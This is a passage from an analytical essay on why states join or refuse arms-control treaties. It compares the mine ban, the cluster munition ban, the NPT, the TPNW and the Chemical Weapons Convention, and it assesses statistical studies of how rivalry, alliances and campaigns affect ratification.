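Britain's reversal on cluster munitions fits this account. Britain had used them in Iraq in 2003 and entered the Oslo Process hoping to keep two types. One was an artillery shell whose bomblets had a self-destruct device that supposedly left very few unexploded. Evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel had used similar bomblets in 2006, undermined that claim. In May 2008, during the final week of talks in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up both types. Neither a new treaty with Russia nor a reduced threat to Britain explains the decision. But Britain had no hostile army on its border, so the campaign only had to overcome the military's attachment to a weapon.

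Karlas objects to the campaign account because all states faced the same worldwide pressure and yet chose differently. A uniform campaign can't by itself explain those differences, but it can have very unequal effects on states that start with different chances of joining. Suppose it multiplies every state's odds of joining by 7.4 (an invented figure). A safe state's chance of joining would rise from 50 to 88 percent, while an exposed state's would rise only from 2 to 13 percent. Threat explains why the exposed state is still likely to refuse, but the safe state might not have joined without the campaign.

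Survival analysis tends to hide this kind of influence. Worldwide pressure raises the baseline hazard that all states share, while the hazard ratios measure only differences between states. A study could therefore find a strong effect of threat and no separate effect of the campaign, even if the treaty had members at all only because of the campaign. The totals in Karlas's article suggest that the campaign was important, since the CCW had 125 parties after about 40 years and the mine ban passed that number within six.

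Campaign pressure also varied between countries. Campaigners can work more easily where newspapers are free and ministers fear voters, so Karlas's finding that democracy helps explain which states joined may partly reflect the campaign's influence. Bae tested civil liberties and found no statistically significant effect, but the predicted chance of signing still rose from 43 percent in the least free states to 73 percent in the freest. That difference is too large to dismiss on the basis of one uncertain estimate. A better test would count campaign groups, press coverage and meetings with officials in each country before its government decided.

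The campaign against landmines also changed policy in the United States, which has not joined the ban, so membership alone can understate what a campaign achieves. The political scientist Adam Bower followed 25 years of American landmine policy and found that officials, drawn into repeated arguments about the harm mines do, gradually made concessions to their critics. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would observe almost all of the ban without joining it. The exception was the Korean Peninsula, where the military case for mines was strongest.

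### Three states that threat gets wrong

Afghanistan joined both bans, although its security exposure suggested it would refuse. It was fighting an insurgency, and its neighbour and rival Pakistan was outside both bans. Afghanistan joined the mine ban in 2002. Its government went to the signing conference for the cluster munition ban in December 2008 intending not to sign, but changed its mind during the conference and ratified in 2011. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, lists Afghanistan among the members that still have contaminated land. Other countries' forces had dropped most of the cluster munitions there, so for Afghans the weapon was mainly a danger left in the ground, much as mines were for Lebanon.

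Brazil has not fought a neighbour since 1870 and joined the mine ban in 1999, but it has stayed out of the ban on cluster munitions. Brazilian companies have made and exported rockets that carry them. Its industry's stake in these weapons explains Brazil's refusal far better than any military threat does. A model that measured exposure by threat alone would have predicted that Brazil would join.

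Tonga acceded to the mine ban only in June 2025, more than 27 years after the treaty opened for signature, although it has no enemy and no arms industry. A small government has few officials to prepare treaties for approval, and a ban on mines is not urgent for a country that has none. A forecast based only on threats would have put Tonga among the first states to join.

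## Which states joined the nuclear treaties?

A state deciding whether to give up landmines thinks mainly about its enemies, but a state deciding whether to join a nuclear treaty must also consider its protector, because dozens of states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. The United States promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and opposes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), so comparing the two shows how much a protector's wishes matter. States under a superpower's protection mostly joined the NPT sooner than others, and almost none of them has joined the TPNW.

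### Rivals and allies in the NPT

The NPT divides its members into two classes. As Gibbons (2021) explains, states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. All other members promised never to seek them and to accept safeguards, which are checks on their civilian nuclear work. These members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

Only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the treaty, according to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 years*. With so few refusals, there is little to learn from who joined, so researchers have mostly studied when states joined. *Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 paper by Way and Sasikumar, is one such study. According to O'Mahoney's *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020), it considered many economic and security motives and how these combine, such as a dangerous neighbourhood with a defence pact, or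 advanced industry with high energy needs. The combinations matter because a threatened state can more easily do without a bomb if it has a strong ally.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, put numbers on rivalry and protection. Verdier started from a model in which each state has a local rival and can build nuclear weapons at a cost c. If only one of the two builds them, it gains z and the other loses z, so z measures how intense the rivalry is. If both build, each has simply wasted c. Building improves a state's position by z − c whatever the rival does: from 0 to z − c if the rival is unarmed, and from −z to −c if the rival is armed. The superpowers offer a benefit a for joining and threaten a sanction d for staying out. A state joins if

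a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose that c is 2 and d is 1 (invented figures). A state with a mild rivalry (z = 4) will join for a benefit of 1, one with a serious rivalry (z = 8) needs 5, and one with a bitter rivalry (z = 20) needs 17. Offering all three 17 would be wasteful, so the superpowers do better to write a treaty worth 1 to every member, add a private security guarantee worth 4 for the second state, and give up on the third. Verdier sorts real states in much this way. Mexico and Senegal joined quickly for the treaty's benefits alone, NATO and Soviet-bloc states also had a superpower's protection, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

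Verdier then ran a Cox model on 157 states, of which 151 ratified. A state counted as having an enduring rivalry if it had at least six militarized disputes with the same opponent over twenty years.

| Characteristic | Change in the hazard of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, which links the United States and Latin America | −57% |
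| Income per head well above average (by one standard deviation) | −35% |
| Population well above average (by one standard deviation) | −23% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

A rivalry multiplies the hazard of joining by 0.59, and a superpower's security guarantee multiplies it by 1.71. The product is almost exactly 1, so a state with both a rival and a superpower ally joined about as quickly as a state with neither. This is good evidence that threat can slow joining and dependence on an ally can speed it up. A forecaster who looked only at South Korea's enemies would have expected it to join later than it did.

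The 41 percent figure is an average. The effect of rivalry failed the test for staying constant over time, so it may have been larger in some years and smaller in others. The model also assumes that a guarantee helps a safe state as much as a threatened one, which Way and Sasikumar had reason to doubt.

Latin America doesn't fit the pattern. Its states had an American guarantee through the Rio Pact, but the two effects together make their hazard of joining about a quarter lower than that of states with no guarantee. Verdier had no ready explanation. The region already had its own treaty against nuclear weapons, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which may have made the NPT less urgent.

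Verdier's formula implies, oddly, that what a state demands in return for joining doesn't depend on whether its rival joins. The data give some reason to doubt this. States were quicker to ratify after their neighbours had, although the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10 percent level). Argentina and Brazil, rivals for decades, both stayed out until the 1990s. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

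### Pressure from allies and suppliers

A security guarantee could speed up ratification because a protected state has less need of a bomb, or because its protector can demand that it join. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman emphasize the protector's demands. They argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. The superpowers colluded to coerce the few that still wanted the bomb, which was feasible only because there were so few of them.

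Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think France and China changed the superpowers' minds by becoming much more difficult allies once they had the bomb. To test the theory, they collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and found that the reactions fit the theory's predictions.

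In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the superpowers' motive for turning against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks they did so mainly because each could now destroy the other, and both wanted to stabilize Europe. Moscow worried most about West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. If Nuti is right, how hard a superpower pressed a state depended on the superpower's wider strategy as well as its dislike of new nuclear powers.

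American policy toward Japan supports Nuti on this point. In 1969 President Nixon ordered "no arm twisting" of other states over the NPT. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, secretly let Japan know that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. Five days after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. Within two years Italy, Japan and South Korea had all ratified.

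O'Mahoney used newly available government documents to find out why. In Italy and Japan, the test helped opponents of ratification, who argued that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were failing and that their country should keep its options open. But it also alarmed the United States and Canada, which supplied nuclear fuel and technology. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that they might lose these supplies unless they ratified. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and a reactor for South Korea conditional on ratification. Many scholars, including Verdier as well as Way and Sasikumar, had credited the United States with South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney's documents point to Canada.

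A measure of alliances would capture none of Canada's influence, because Canada had no nuclear weapons and protected no other state. It would also miss the change in American policy. Japan was an American ally with much the same enemies in 1969 and 1976, but the United States opposed Japanese ratification in 1969 and demanded it by 1976.

All three of O'Mahoney's cases ended in ratification, so they can't show how often such pressure fails. A 2009 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that on average NPT members were no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology. That finding may be compatible with O'Mahoney's cases, though they seem to conflict. If a supplier's threat works, the state joins and the supplier never has to cut it off, so data on what suppliers delivered would show little sign of the threat.

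The next treaty will probably lack this kind of backing. Dalton (2026) sees the United States and its allies moving toward more transactional relationships, and examines what would happen if Washington accepted friendly states that built their own nuclear weapons. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urges Washington to open nuclear talks with Russia and China. The 71 percent in Verdier's results comes from decades when Washington and Moscow usually wanted their allies to join, so applying it to a treaty they did not support would be a mistake.

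### Confidence that others would comply

Jeffrey Kaplow doubts that American pressure explains the pattern of membership, because it doesn't account for changes in membership over time. In *Membership* (2022), he argues that states were reluctant to give up the nuclear option until they had reason to think that others would too. They judged this from the number of members, the strength of inspections, the punishment of violators and the record of cooperation. Kaplow uses data on NPT membership and the archives of two states that hesitated, Australia and Switzerland, and finds that these signs of effectiveness explain joining better than American pressure does.

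Kaplow's finding goes against the assumption, common among scholars of international organizations, that a treaty can have demanding rules or many members but not both. Stricter inspections make membership more burdensome, but they also raise the probability that a rival is keeping its promise, which is p in the rule for one state's decision.

Verdier's results support part of this argument. The main exporters of nuclear technology did not meet as a group for thirteen years from the late 1970s, and inspectors could visit only at times and places arranged with each government. Between 1977 and 1991, a state that had not yet ratified was half as likely to do so at any given time as in the years before and after. More states joined once the exporters tightened their controls and inspections became stricter.

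But the Cold War ended at the same time. South Africa had fewer enemies to fear, and the Soviet Union broke up into new states that needed recognition and aid. Any of these changes could have raised the rate of joining even if the inspectors made no difference.

The two studies disagree about the effect of the number of members. Kaplow treats growing membership as a sign that the treaty works, while Verdier found no noticeable effect of total ratifications. But Verdier's result is weak evidence against Kaplow, because the total is the same for every state in a given year and survival analysis tends to obscure influences that all states share.

 

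### Who joined the nuclear ban

None of the nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the TPNW. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and did so because its parliament insisted. In July 2017 the Netherlands cast the only vote against the text, while 122 states voted in favour and Singapore abstained. NATO governments still call the treaty incompatible with their alliance commitments, according to the European Leadership Network's *At cross purposes* (2026).

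The most detailed study of who joined is *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2023), by Espen Mathy of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Mathy scored all 197 states that could join on how far they had committed by February 2023. The 68 that had ratified or acceded scored 1, the 27 that had only signed scored 0.67, the 40 that had only voted for the text scored 0.33, and the 62 that had done none of these scored 0. Mathy then scored each state on four conditions that might explain its choice.

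| Condition | Measure | States that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Regional pressure | More than about 57% of the other states in its regional group signed or acceded before January 2021 | 91 |
| Local campaign | At least one partner group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) | 106 |
| Nuclear-free zone | It has signed or ratified a treaty banning nuclear weapons from its region | 115 |
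| Security loss | It has nuclear weapons or is under a nuclear umbrella | 44 |

Mathy analysed the scores with qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that reliably go with an outcome. A state's score on a combination, x, is its lowest score on any of the conditions in it. If y is the state's score for joining, then

consistency = (sum of the smaller of x and y for each state) / (sum of x)

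A consistency of 1 means that every state's y is at least as high as its x. Argentina, for example, has strong regional pressure, belongs to a nuclear-free zone and has no nuclear umbrella, so its x is 1. It voted for the TPNW but never signed it, so its y is 0.33. It adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and only 0.33 to the top.

The combination of regional pressure, a commitment to a nuclear-free zone and no security loss stood out, with a consistency of 0.85. It applied to 83 states in Latin America and the Caribbean, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and 70 of them had signed or ratified the treaty. Of the 13 exceptions, eight had voted for the text (Argentina, Liberia, Mauritius, Papua New Guinea, Senegal, the Solomon Islands, Suriname and Tonga) and five had not (the Bahamas, Eswatini, Guinea, Mali and Singapore). Tonga was also one of the last states to join the mine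 ban, so slow government may explain some of these exceptions better than doubt about the treaty does.

Among the other 114 states, only 25 had signed or ratified. That is 22 percent, against 84 percent of the 83.

The link between security and refusal is even stronger. Of the 44 states with nuclear weapons or an umbrella, 43 had neither signed nor voted for the treaty, a consistency of 0.98. The exception is Kazakhstan, which ratified it. Mathy counts Kazakhstan as an umbrella state because he counts every member of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts only Belarus from that alliance, and no umbrella state on its list has joined the treaty.

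Protected states made up less than half of those that stayed out. By February 2023, 102 states had neither signed nor ratified, and 59 of them had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear umbrella. A forecaster who relied on this measure of exposure would have been right about nearly all of the protected states but would have had no basis for predicting that most of the others would stay out.

Mathy checked the results with a logistic regression that counted only ratification as joining. Regional pressure and a nuclear-free-zone treaty both made ratification significantly more likely, and security loss made it significantly less likely. Local campaign groups had no significant effect. They also made little difference in the original analysis, where consistency among states with the three favourable conditions was 0.86 for those with an ICAN partner and 0.84 for those without. For example, Chile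 had two partner groups and Ecuador had none, and both joined.

Campaigning may still have helped. More than 400 of ICAN's 650 partners were in the United States or allied countries, where governments are hardest to persuade, so the measure partly reflects where campaigners thought they were most needed. It also gives a country with one small group the same score as a country with dozens of large ones. Ecuador's delegate told the negotiators that they would not have been there without civil society. As with landmines, a comparison between countries can miss the effect of a worldwide campaign.

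### Could anyone have forecast it?

The study's weak point is its measure of regional pressure, which Mathy based on the 88 states that signed or acceded before the treaty entered into force in January 2021. Only 95 states had signed or ratified by February 2023, so nearly all of the decisions the study tries to explain also went into the measure used to explain them. Mathy left each state's own signature out of its score, but neighbouring states' signatures still count in each other's scores.

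Suppose that ten states in one region each have a 90 percent chance of signing, perhaps because none has a nuclear ally, while ten states in another region each have a 10 percent chance. States whose neighbours mostly signed will have signed about nine times as often as the rest, so Mathy's method would probably find strong regional pressure even though each state decided alone.

States may well influence their neighbours' decisions to ratify. *Rethinking Ratification*, a 2009 paper on nuclear-free zones by Matthew Fuhrmann and Xiaojun Li, found that ratification spreads within regions. As Mathy describes their argument, a state feels little urgency when few of its neighbours have ratified, but more pressure as others do. To separate this influence from shared circumstances, a researcher would have to test whether each state became more likely to join after its neighbours did. A single score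 for the whole period can't show this, so the test would need a method such as survival analysis.

Forecasters face a more basic difficulty because no state has signed on the day a treaty opens, so every state's regional pressure is zero. The other two conditions, being committed to a nuclear-free zone and not being under a nuclear umbrella, were already known in 2017. Of the 115 states committed to a zone, four were under an umbrella (Australia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan). At least 70 of the other 111 (63 percent) had signed or ratified by 2023. This would have been a useful forecast, but much less impressive than 84 percent. New cases also arrive slowly, since the treaty gained only six parties between February 2023 and the end of 2025.

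Security also affects whether states join nuclear-free zones. Fuhrmann and Li also found that threats discourage states from creating such zones. There is none in Europe, South Asia or the Middle East, where states have had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Mathy argues that the zones have an effect because states like to act consistently with earlier promises. That may be right, but a state that felt safe enough to give up nuclear weapons in the 1990s probably still felt safe enough in 2017. If so, zone membership is a second measure of security exposure, and Mathy's study understates how much security matters.

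### What a yes-or-no measure of security misses

Singapore refused to join the TPNW even though it had every condition that favours joining. All the other members of ASEAN, its regional association, signed. But Singapore lets the US Navy use its bases under a 2005 agreement, and some governments read the TPNW as forbidding ships with nuclear weapons to pass through a member's waters. Southeast Asia's nuclear-free-zone treaty lets each state decide whether to allow such passage. Singapore proposed similar wording for the TPNW, and when this was not adopted, it abstained from the vote to adopt the treaty.

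Mathy concludes that the measure of security is at fault, not the model. This is reasonable for Singapore, but the same explanation could excuse any wrong prediction, since a researcher can nearly always find some security worry in a state that refused. A fair test would apply a broader measure, chosen in advance, to every state. Counting every state with American military ties would probably correct the prediction for Singapore but make the one for the Philippines wrong, since the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and signed the TPNW.

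Argentina is harder to explain. It voted for the treaty in 2017, but from 2018 it abstained on the yearly UN resolutions that urge states to join, saying it was still analysing the text. Its old rival Brazil has signed, as have most of Argentina's partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur. In one poll, 85 percent of Argentines favoured eliminating all nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn, then head of ICAN, blamed American pressure. She had an interest in that explanation because she was campaigning for the treaty, but it would fit what happened to Japan and South Korea in the 1970s, when a supplier or ally with something to withhold changed a government's decision. A list of alliances would not have revealed such pressure in advance.

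## Why did almost every state join the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties in August 2025, or 98 percent of the 197 states that could belong, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Like the TPNW, it bans an entire class of weapon and lets no member keep any, yet many states with bitter enemies have joined. If danger keeps states out of arms treaties, the convention should have many holdouts, but it has only four. Israel signed in January 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed or acceded.

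Of the four states outside the convention, only North Korea is a clear case of a threatened state keeping its weapons. It did not formally reply to any of the OPCW's approaches in the year the report covers. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and sends officials to the organisation's meetings, so it looks more like Tonga with the mine ban, a new or small government that has not yet done the paperwork. Egypt and Israel each give a reason that involves other states' weapons.

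### What did members have to give up?

Most members gave up very little by joining. Only eight have ever declared a stock of chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The other 185 gave up only the option of building one. Under the rule for one state's decision, they had almost nothing to lose from restraint, so their membership is weak evidence that threats don't matter.

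Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and more than nine-tenths of it belonged to Russia and the United States. All of the declared stock has since been destroyed, as Ouvry, a maker of protective suits, notes in its account of the OPCW. Because the two largest owners accepted the same ban as everyone else, other states lost an obvious excuse for refusing to join. The NPT, by contrast, let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

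This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the order of events complicates it. The convention needed 65 ratifications to enter into force and had them by October 1996. The two big owners of chemical weapons ratified later, the United States in April 1997 and Russia that November. Both had signed on the first day, however, so the other governments may have trusted them to ratify.

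The superpowers' sacrifice is also hard to judge because chemical weapons had little military value. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up even retaliating with chemical weapons once a treaty took effect. Gas depends on the wind, and troops with masks and suits can fight through it, though more slowly. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) quotes a 1968 UN report describing the destructive power of nuclear weapons as "several orders of magnitude greater" than that of chemical and biological weapons.

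The low military value of chemical weapons can be overstated. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) has a section headed "Banning a proven weapon", and armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War and again in Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Gas works best against people without protection, so a poor state facing a poor enemy might value it more than the United States did.

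Poor Toulabi built a new dataset of chemical and biological weapons programmes to test whether states treat these weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones, an idea the paper's title calls a myth. But the test concerns which states build the weapons, so it doesn't settle whether states that valued them less were quicker to join the convention.

### Inspection and trade

Every member accepts inspection. According to WFUNA, the OPCW checks declared military and industrial sites, and a member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit where inspectors go if it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. These rules address the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors sent to look for one weapon will learn about everything else.

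Whether the rules work is less clear, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Critics in Washington thought the ban could not be verified at all. Still, some statistical evidence suggests that states like treaties with strong institutions. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied ratifications between 1976 and 2020. States were faster to join treaties with precise rules and treaties that delegated more, for example by assigning monitoring to an independent body. They were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation. From these findings, we would expect states to join the chemical convention faster because of its precise rules and strong inspectorate, but slower because of its strict duties.

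The trade rules are more unusual. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, starting with those that have little or no peaceful use. Members may not trade chemicals on the first two lists with non-members, and to sell them chemicals on the third, they must obtain a certificate that the buyer's purpose is peaceful. The ban on trading the second list took effect in April 2000, three years after the convention itself. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (1999), a short news item, listed two of the affected products, one used in flame retardants and insecticides and the other in dyeing cloth.

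A state could therefore lose business by staying out even if it had no interest in the weapons. In the United States, the main chemical industry lobby supported ratification, and exporters would have faced stricter limits if the Senate had rejected the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* critically reports both facts and suggests that the industry hoped to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Whatever the industry's motive, the trade rules gave ratification a wealthy domestic supporter, which the mine ban never had.

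Article XI of the convention also promises members freer exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Zanders, a specialist in chemical disarmament, argues that this may be the only reason many developing countries with few security worries joined, and that in other situations it makes no difference. If he is right, trade explains why safe states joined but not why threatened ones did. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, some members complain that the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, restricts sales even to convention members in good standing.

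### How quickly did states join?

Few statistical studies look at this convention alone. Karlas says that studies of ratification are very scarce outside the NPT and the treaties on inhumane weapons. Published membership counts allow a rough check of the trade rules' effect on membership.

| Date | Parties | States outside (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | 87 | 105 |
| November 1999 | 126 | 66 |
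| April 2001 | 143 | 49 |

The second count comes from StrategyPage and the third from the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Convention Signatories and States-Parties* (2001). In the first period, 39 of the 105 states outside the convention joined in about 31 months, or roughly 17 percent of those still outside per year. The trade ban came into force during the next 17 months, and 17 of the remaining 66 states joined, slightly more than the 15 or so expected at the earlier rate.

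A difference of two states is not evidence that governments rushed to beat the deadline. But they had known since 1993 that the trade ban would start three years after the convention took effect, so some may have joined early because of it. The ban could therefore have raised the rate of joining in both periods. A proper test would check whether states that imported more of the listed chemicals joined sooner, as they should have if trade mattered.

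Rivalry could have slowed states in joining the convention and still left membership nearly universal, because a lower hazard only delays states in joining a popular treaty. Suppose rivalry cut the hazard by 41 percent, as Verdier found for the NPT, lowering the annual rate of joining from 17 to 10 percent. Of the states outside the convention in 1997, 84 percent of those without rivals would have joined after ten years, against 65 percent of those with rivals. After 28 years, the shares would be over 99 percent and 95 percent. A forecaster can nearly ignore rivalry when predicting whether a state will *ever* join such a popular treaty, but not when predicting whether it will join in the first five years.

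### India and Pakistan

Pairs of enemies provide the clearest evidence against a simple rule. The table shows where five pairs stood on the mine ban and the chemical convention as of late 2025.

| Rivals | Members of the Mine Ban Treaty | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Neither | Both |
| North and South Korea | Neither | South Korea |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | Neither | Both |
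| Iran and Iraq | Iraq | Both |
| Egypt and Israel | Neither | Neither |

Predicting refusal from rivalry alone gives the correct answer for nine of these ten states on mines but only three of the ten on chemical weapons. The pairs are well-known rivals rather than a random sample, but each state has the same enemies in both cases, so the difference must come from the weapon or the treaty.

India and Pakistan had fought three wars by the time the convention opened, and both still refuse to join the NPT. In 1992 they promised each other not to develop, make or use chemical weapons. India ratified the convention in September 1996, without waiting for Pakistan. In June 1997 it declared a previously undisclosed stock of about 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties and Signatories to The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists India among the first eight states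 to declare production facilities. Pakistan ratified that October, after learning of India's stock, and declared no chemical weapons of its own.

Pakistan could have refused to join out of fear of India, or tried to free-ride, since India had already committed to destroying its chemical weapons whether or not Pakistan joined. Pakistan's decision to join makes sense if chemical weapons were worth little to it. Both countries were close to having usable nuclear weapons, which they tested in May 1998, and a nuclear deterrent made chemical weapons nearly redundant, so even small benefits of membership could justify joining. This explanation also fits both countries' refusal to join the NPT, but it relies on guessing how much the two governments valued their weapons.

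India and Pakistan may have joined because each expected the other to, but South Korea ratified on 28 April 1997 while North Korea stayed outside with what was believed to be a large arsenal. South Korea had its own chemical weapons and destroyed them. It could join despite the threat from a non-member rival because it had other ways to deter an attack: strong conventional forces and an alliance with the United States, which had also given up chemical weapons.

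### Egypt and Israel

Both states in this pair refused, so the rivalry rule predicts their decisions correctly, though probably for the wrong reason. They have had a peace treaty since 1979 and have not fought a war since 1973. Their rivalry is milder than India's with Pakistan when measured by the number of recent disputes.

Egypt's governments have long said that they will not join the convention while Israel stays outside the NPT. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 and got no Israeli commitment in return, and refusing the chemical convention is one of its few remaining sources of leverage. In 1990 President Hosni Mubarak proposed ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. On this view, even a militarily useless weapon can keep a state out of a treaty if its government hopes to trade it for something.

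Israel's stated condition is different. In 2013 its foreign ministry pointed out that neighbours with chemical weapons had not joined and had said they would not do so even if Israel ratified. Israel may also be holding back because a rival could request a challenge inspection to get inspectors close to its nuclear reactor at Dimona. It remains involved with the convention. According to the OPCW, six Israeli representatives attended the members' 2024 conference as observers, and Israel's ambassador spoke.

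Greece and Turkey joined the mine ban on the same day, so neither was bound before the other. If Israel and Egypt joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same way, that would meet part of Israel's condition but not Egypt's, which concerns nuclear weapons. A statistical model that scores whether a state's rival belongs to the same treaty would miss Egypt's condition.

Hostility to Israel doesn't explain who joined in the rest of the region either. Algeria signed on the first day and ratified in 1995. Saudi Arabia and Jordan joined in the 1990s, and Lebanon, which has never made peace with Israel, joined in 2008. Palestine submitted its accession in December 2017 and withdrew it ten days later, as *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* (2018) recounts, but it joined in May 2018. The Palestinians had an extra reason to join, since joining treaties supports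 their claim to be a state. Egypt's public statement of what it wanted before it would join was the best predictor of its decision. Forecasters should read such statements, though a government can also set an impossible condition to hide that it would have refused anyway.

### Syria

For years Syria took much the same position as Egypt and kept a large chemical arsenal with Israel in mind. An archived copy of the OPCW's *Non-Member States* page from October 2013 still lists Syria among seven states outside the convention, although it had already submitted its accession by then.

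On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. Russia, Syria's protector, proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on Syria's weapons, which the UN Security Council backed with resolution 2118. The OPCW still sends monthly reports under that decision, including *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

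The speed with which Syria joined is hard to explain without the threat of attack, although the United States might not have carried it out. Britain's parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress had not approved the strikes. Russian pressure probably mattered too, because Syria depended on Russia for weapons and diplomatic cover.

Syria's rivalry with Israel had not changed, so a model based on rivalry would have predicted another year of refusal. A model that counted any threat as a reason to refuse would have rated accession even less likely, because Syria was in much greater danger in September 2013 than a year earlier. The model needs to separate dangers that the weapon helps against from dangers that a state can escape by giving the weapon up.

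In Verdier's formula, the second kind is part of d, the sanction for staying out. With the earlier figures for a bitter rivalry, the state demands a benefit of 17 to join. If the threat of bombing raises d from 1 to 18, it will join without any benefit. But it may not intend to comply. Syria's forces kept using poison gas after joining, and the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. They restored them only in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports.

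Other holdouts besides Syria joined under outside pressure. In 1999, StrategyPage named Egypt, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Serbia (then Yugoslavia) and Syria as refusers. Libya joined in 2004 after agreeing to dismantle its weapons programmes in return for an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West. Iraq joined in 2009 under the government that followed the American invasion. Yugoslavia joined in April 2000, a year after NATO bombed it and days before the trade ban took effect, so either may have influenced its decision, or neither. Nobody in 1999 could have used these states' own security exposure to predict when they would join, because the timing depended heavily on later US decisions.

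## Does the effect of threats survive when many treaties are studied together?

The effect of rivalry seems to vary from treaty to treaty. It delayed states in joining the NPT but kept almost none of them out of the Chemical Weapons Convention permanently. Two research projects have looked for a pattern across arms control as a whole. Onderco and Vignoli found that states with rivals take longer to ratify disarmament treaties, while Risse found that such states support arms control at the United Nations about as much as other states do. Both findings can be true, because a vote commits a government to very little, while ratification binds it.

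### Rivalry and ratification

The delay that Onderco and Vignoli found using survival analysis is consistent with Verdier's result for the NPT and Karlas's argument about mines and cluster munitions, so it is probably not peculiar to one treaty.

Alliances seemed to speed up ratification, but the evidence was statistically weak. Verdier found a much clearer effect for the NPT. The difference may come from what the protectors wanted, since the superpowers mostly favoured the NPT but the United States has refused several later bans. If allies hurry to join treaties their protector likes and avoid those it dislikes, an average over many treaties will show little effect even if alliances matter in each case. A forecaster would then need to know the protector's position to predict whether an alliance makes a state more or less likely to join.

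### Rivalry and votes

*External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024) uses votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how much each state supports arms control. Because a yes vote can show support for arms control or opposition to it, Risse and an assistant read 1,178 resolutions from 1994 to 2016 and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken arms control. If a resolution would clearly strengthen it, a yes scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no 0. If a resolution would clearly weaken it, the scores are reversed. Two intermediate categories cover mixed resolutions, on which a sincere supporter of arms control might abstain.

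The scores look sensible. Japan has the highest average, 0.980, and the United States has the lowest, 0.808.

In the dissertation, Risse analysed 135,868 votes, controlling for wealth, democracy, region and many other factors. States with rivals scored 0.001 lower than states without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was much the same when Risse measured threats by militarized disputes instead of rivalries.

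A result like this can mean that there were too few data to detect an effect. Risse therefore decided in advance what size of effect would be worth noticing, and chose −0.005. This is the drop that would result if a state moved one step against arms control, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, on one resolution in a hundred. The 90 percent interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from −0.004 to 0.002, which excludes a drop of that size.

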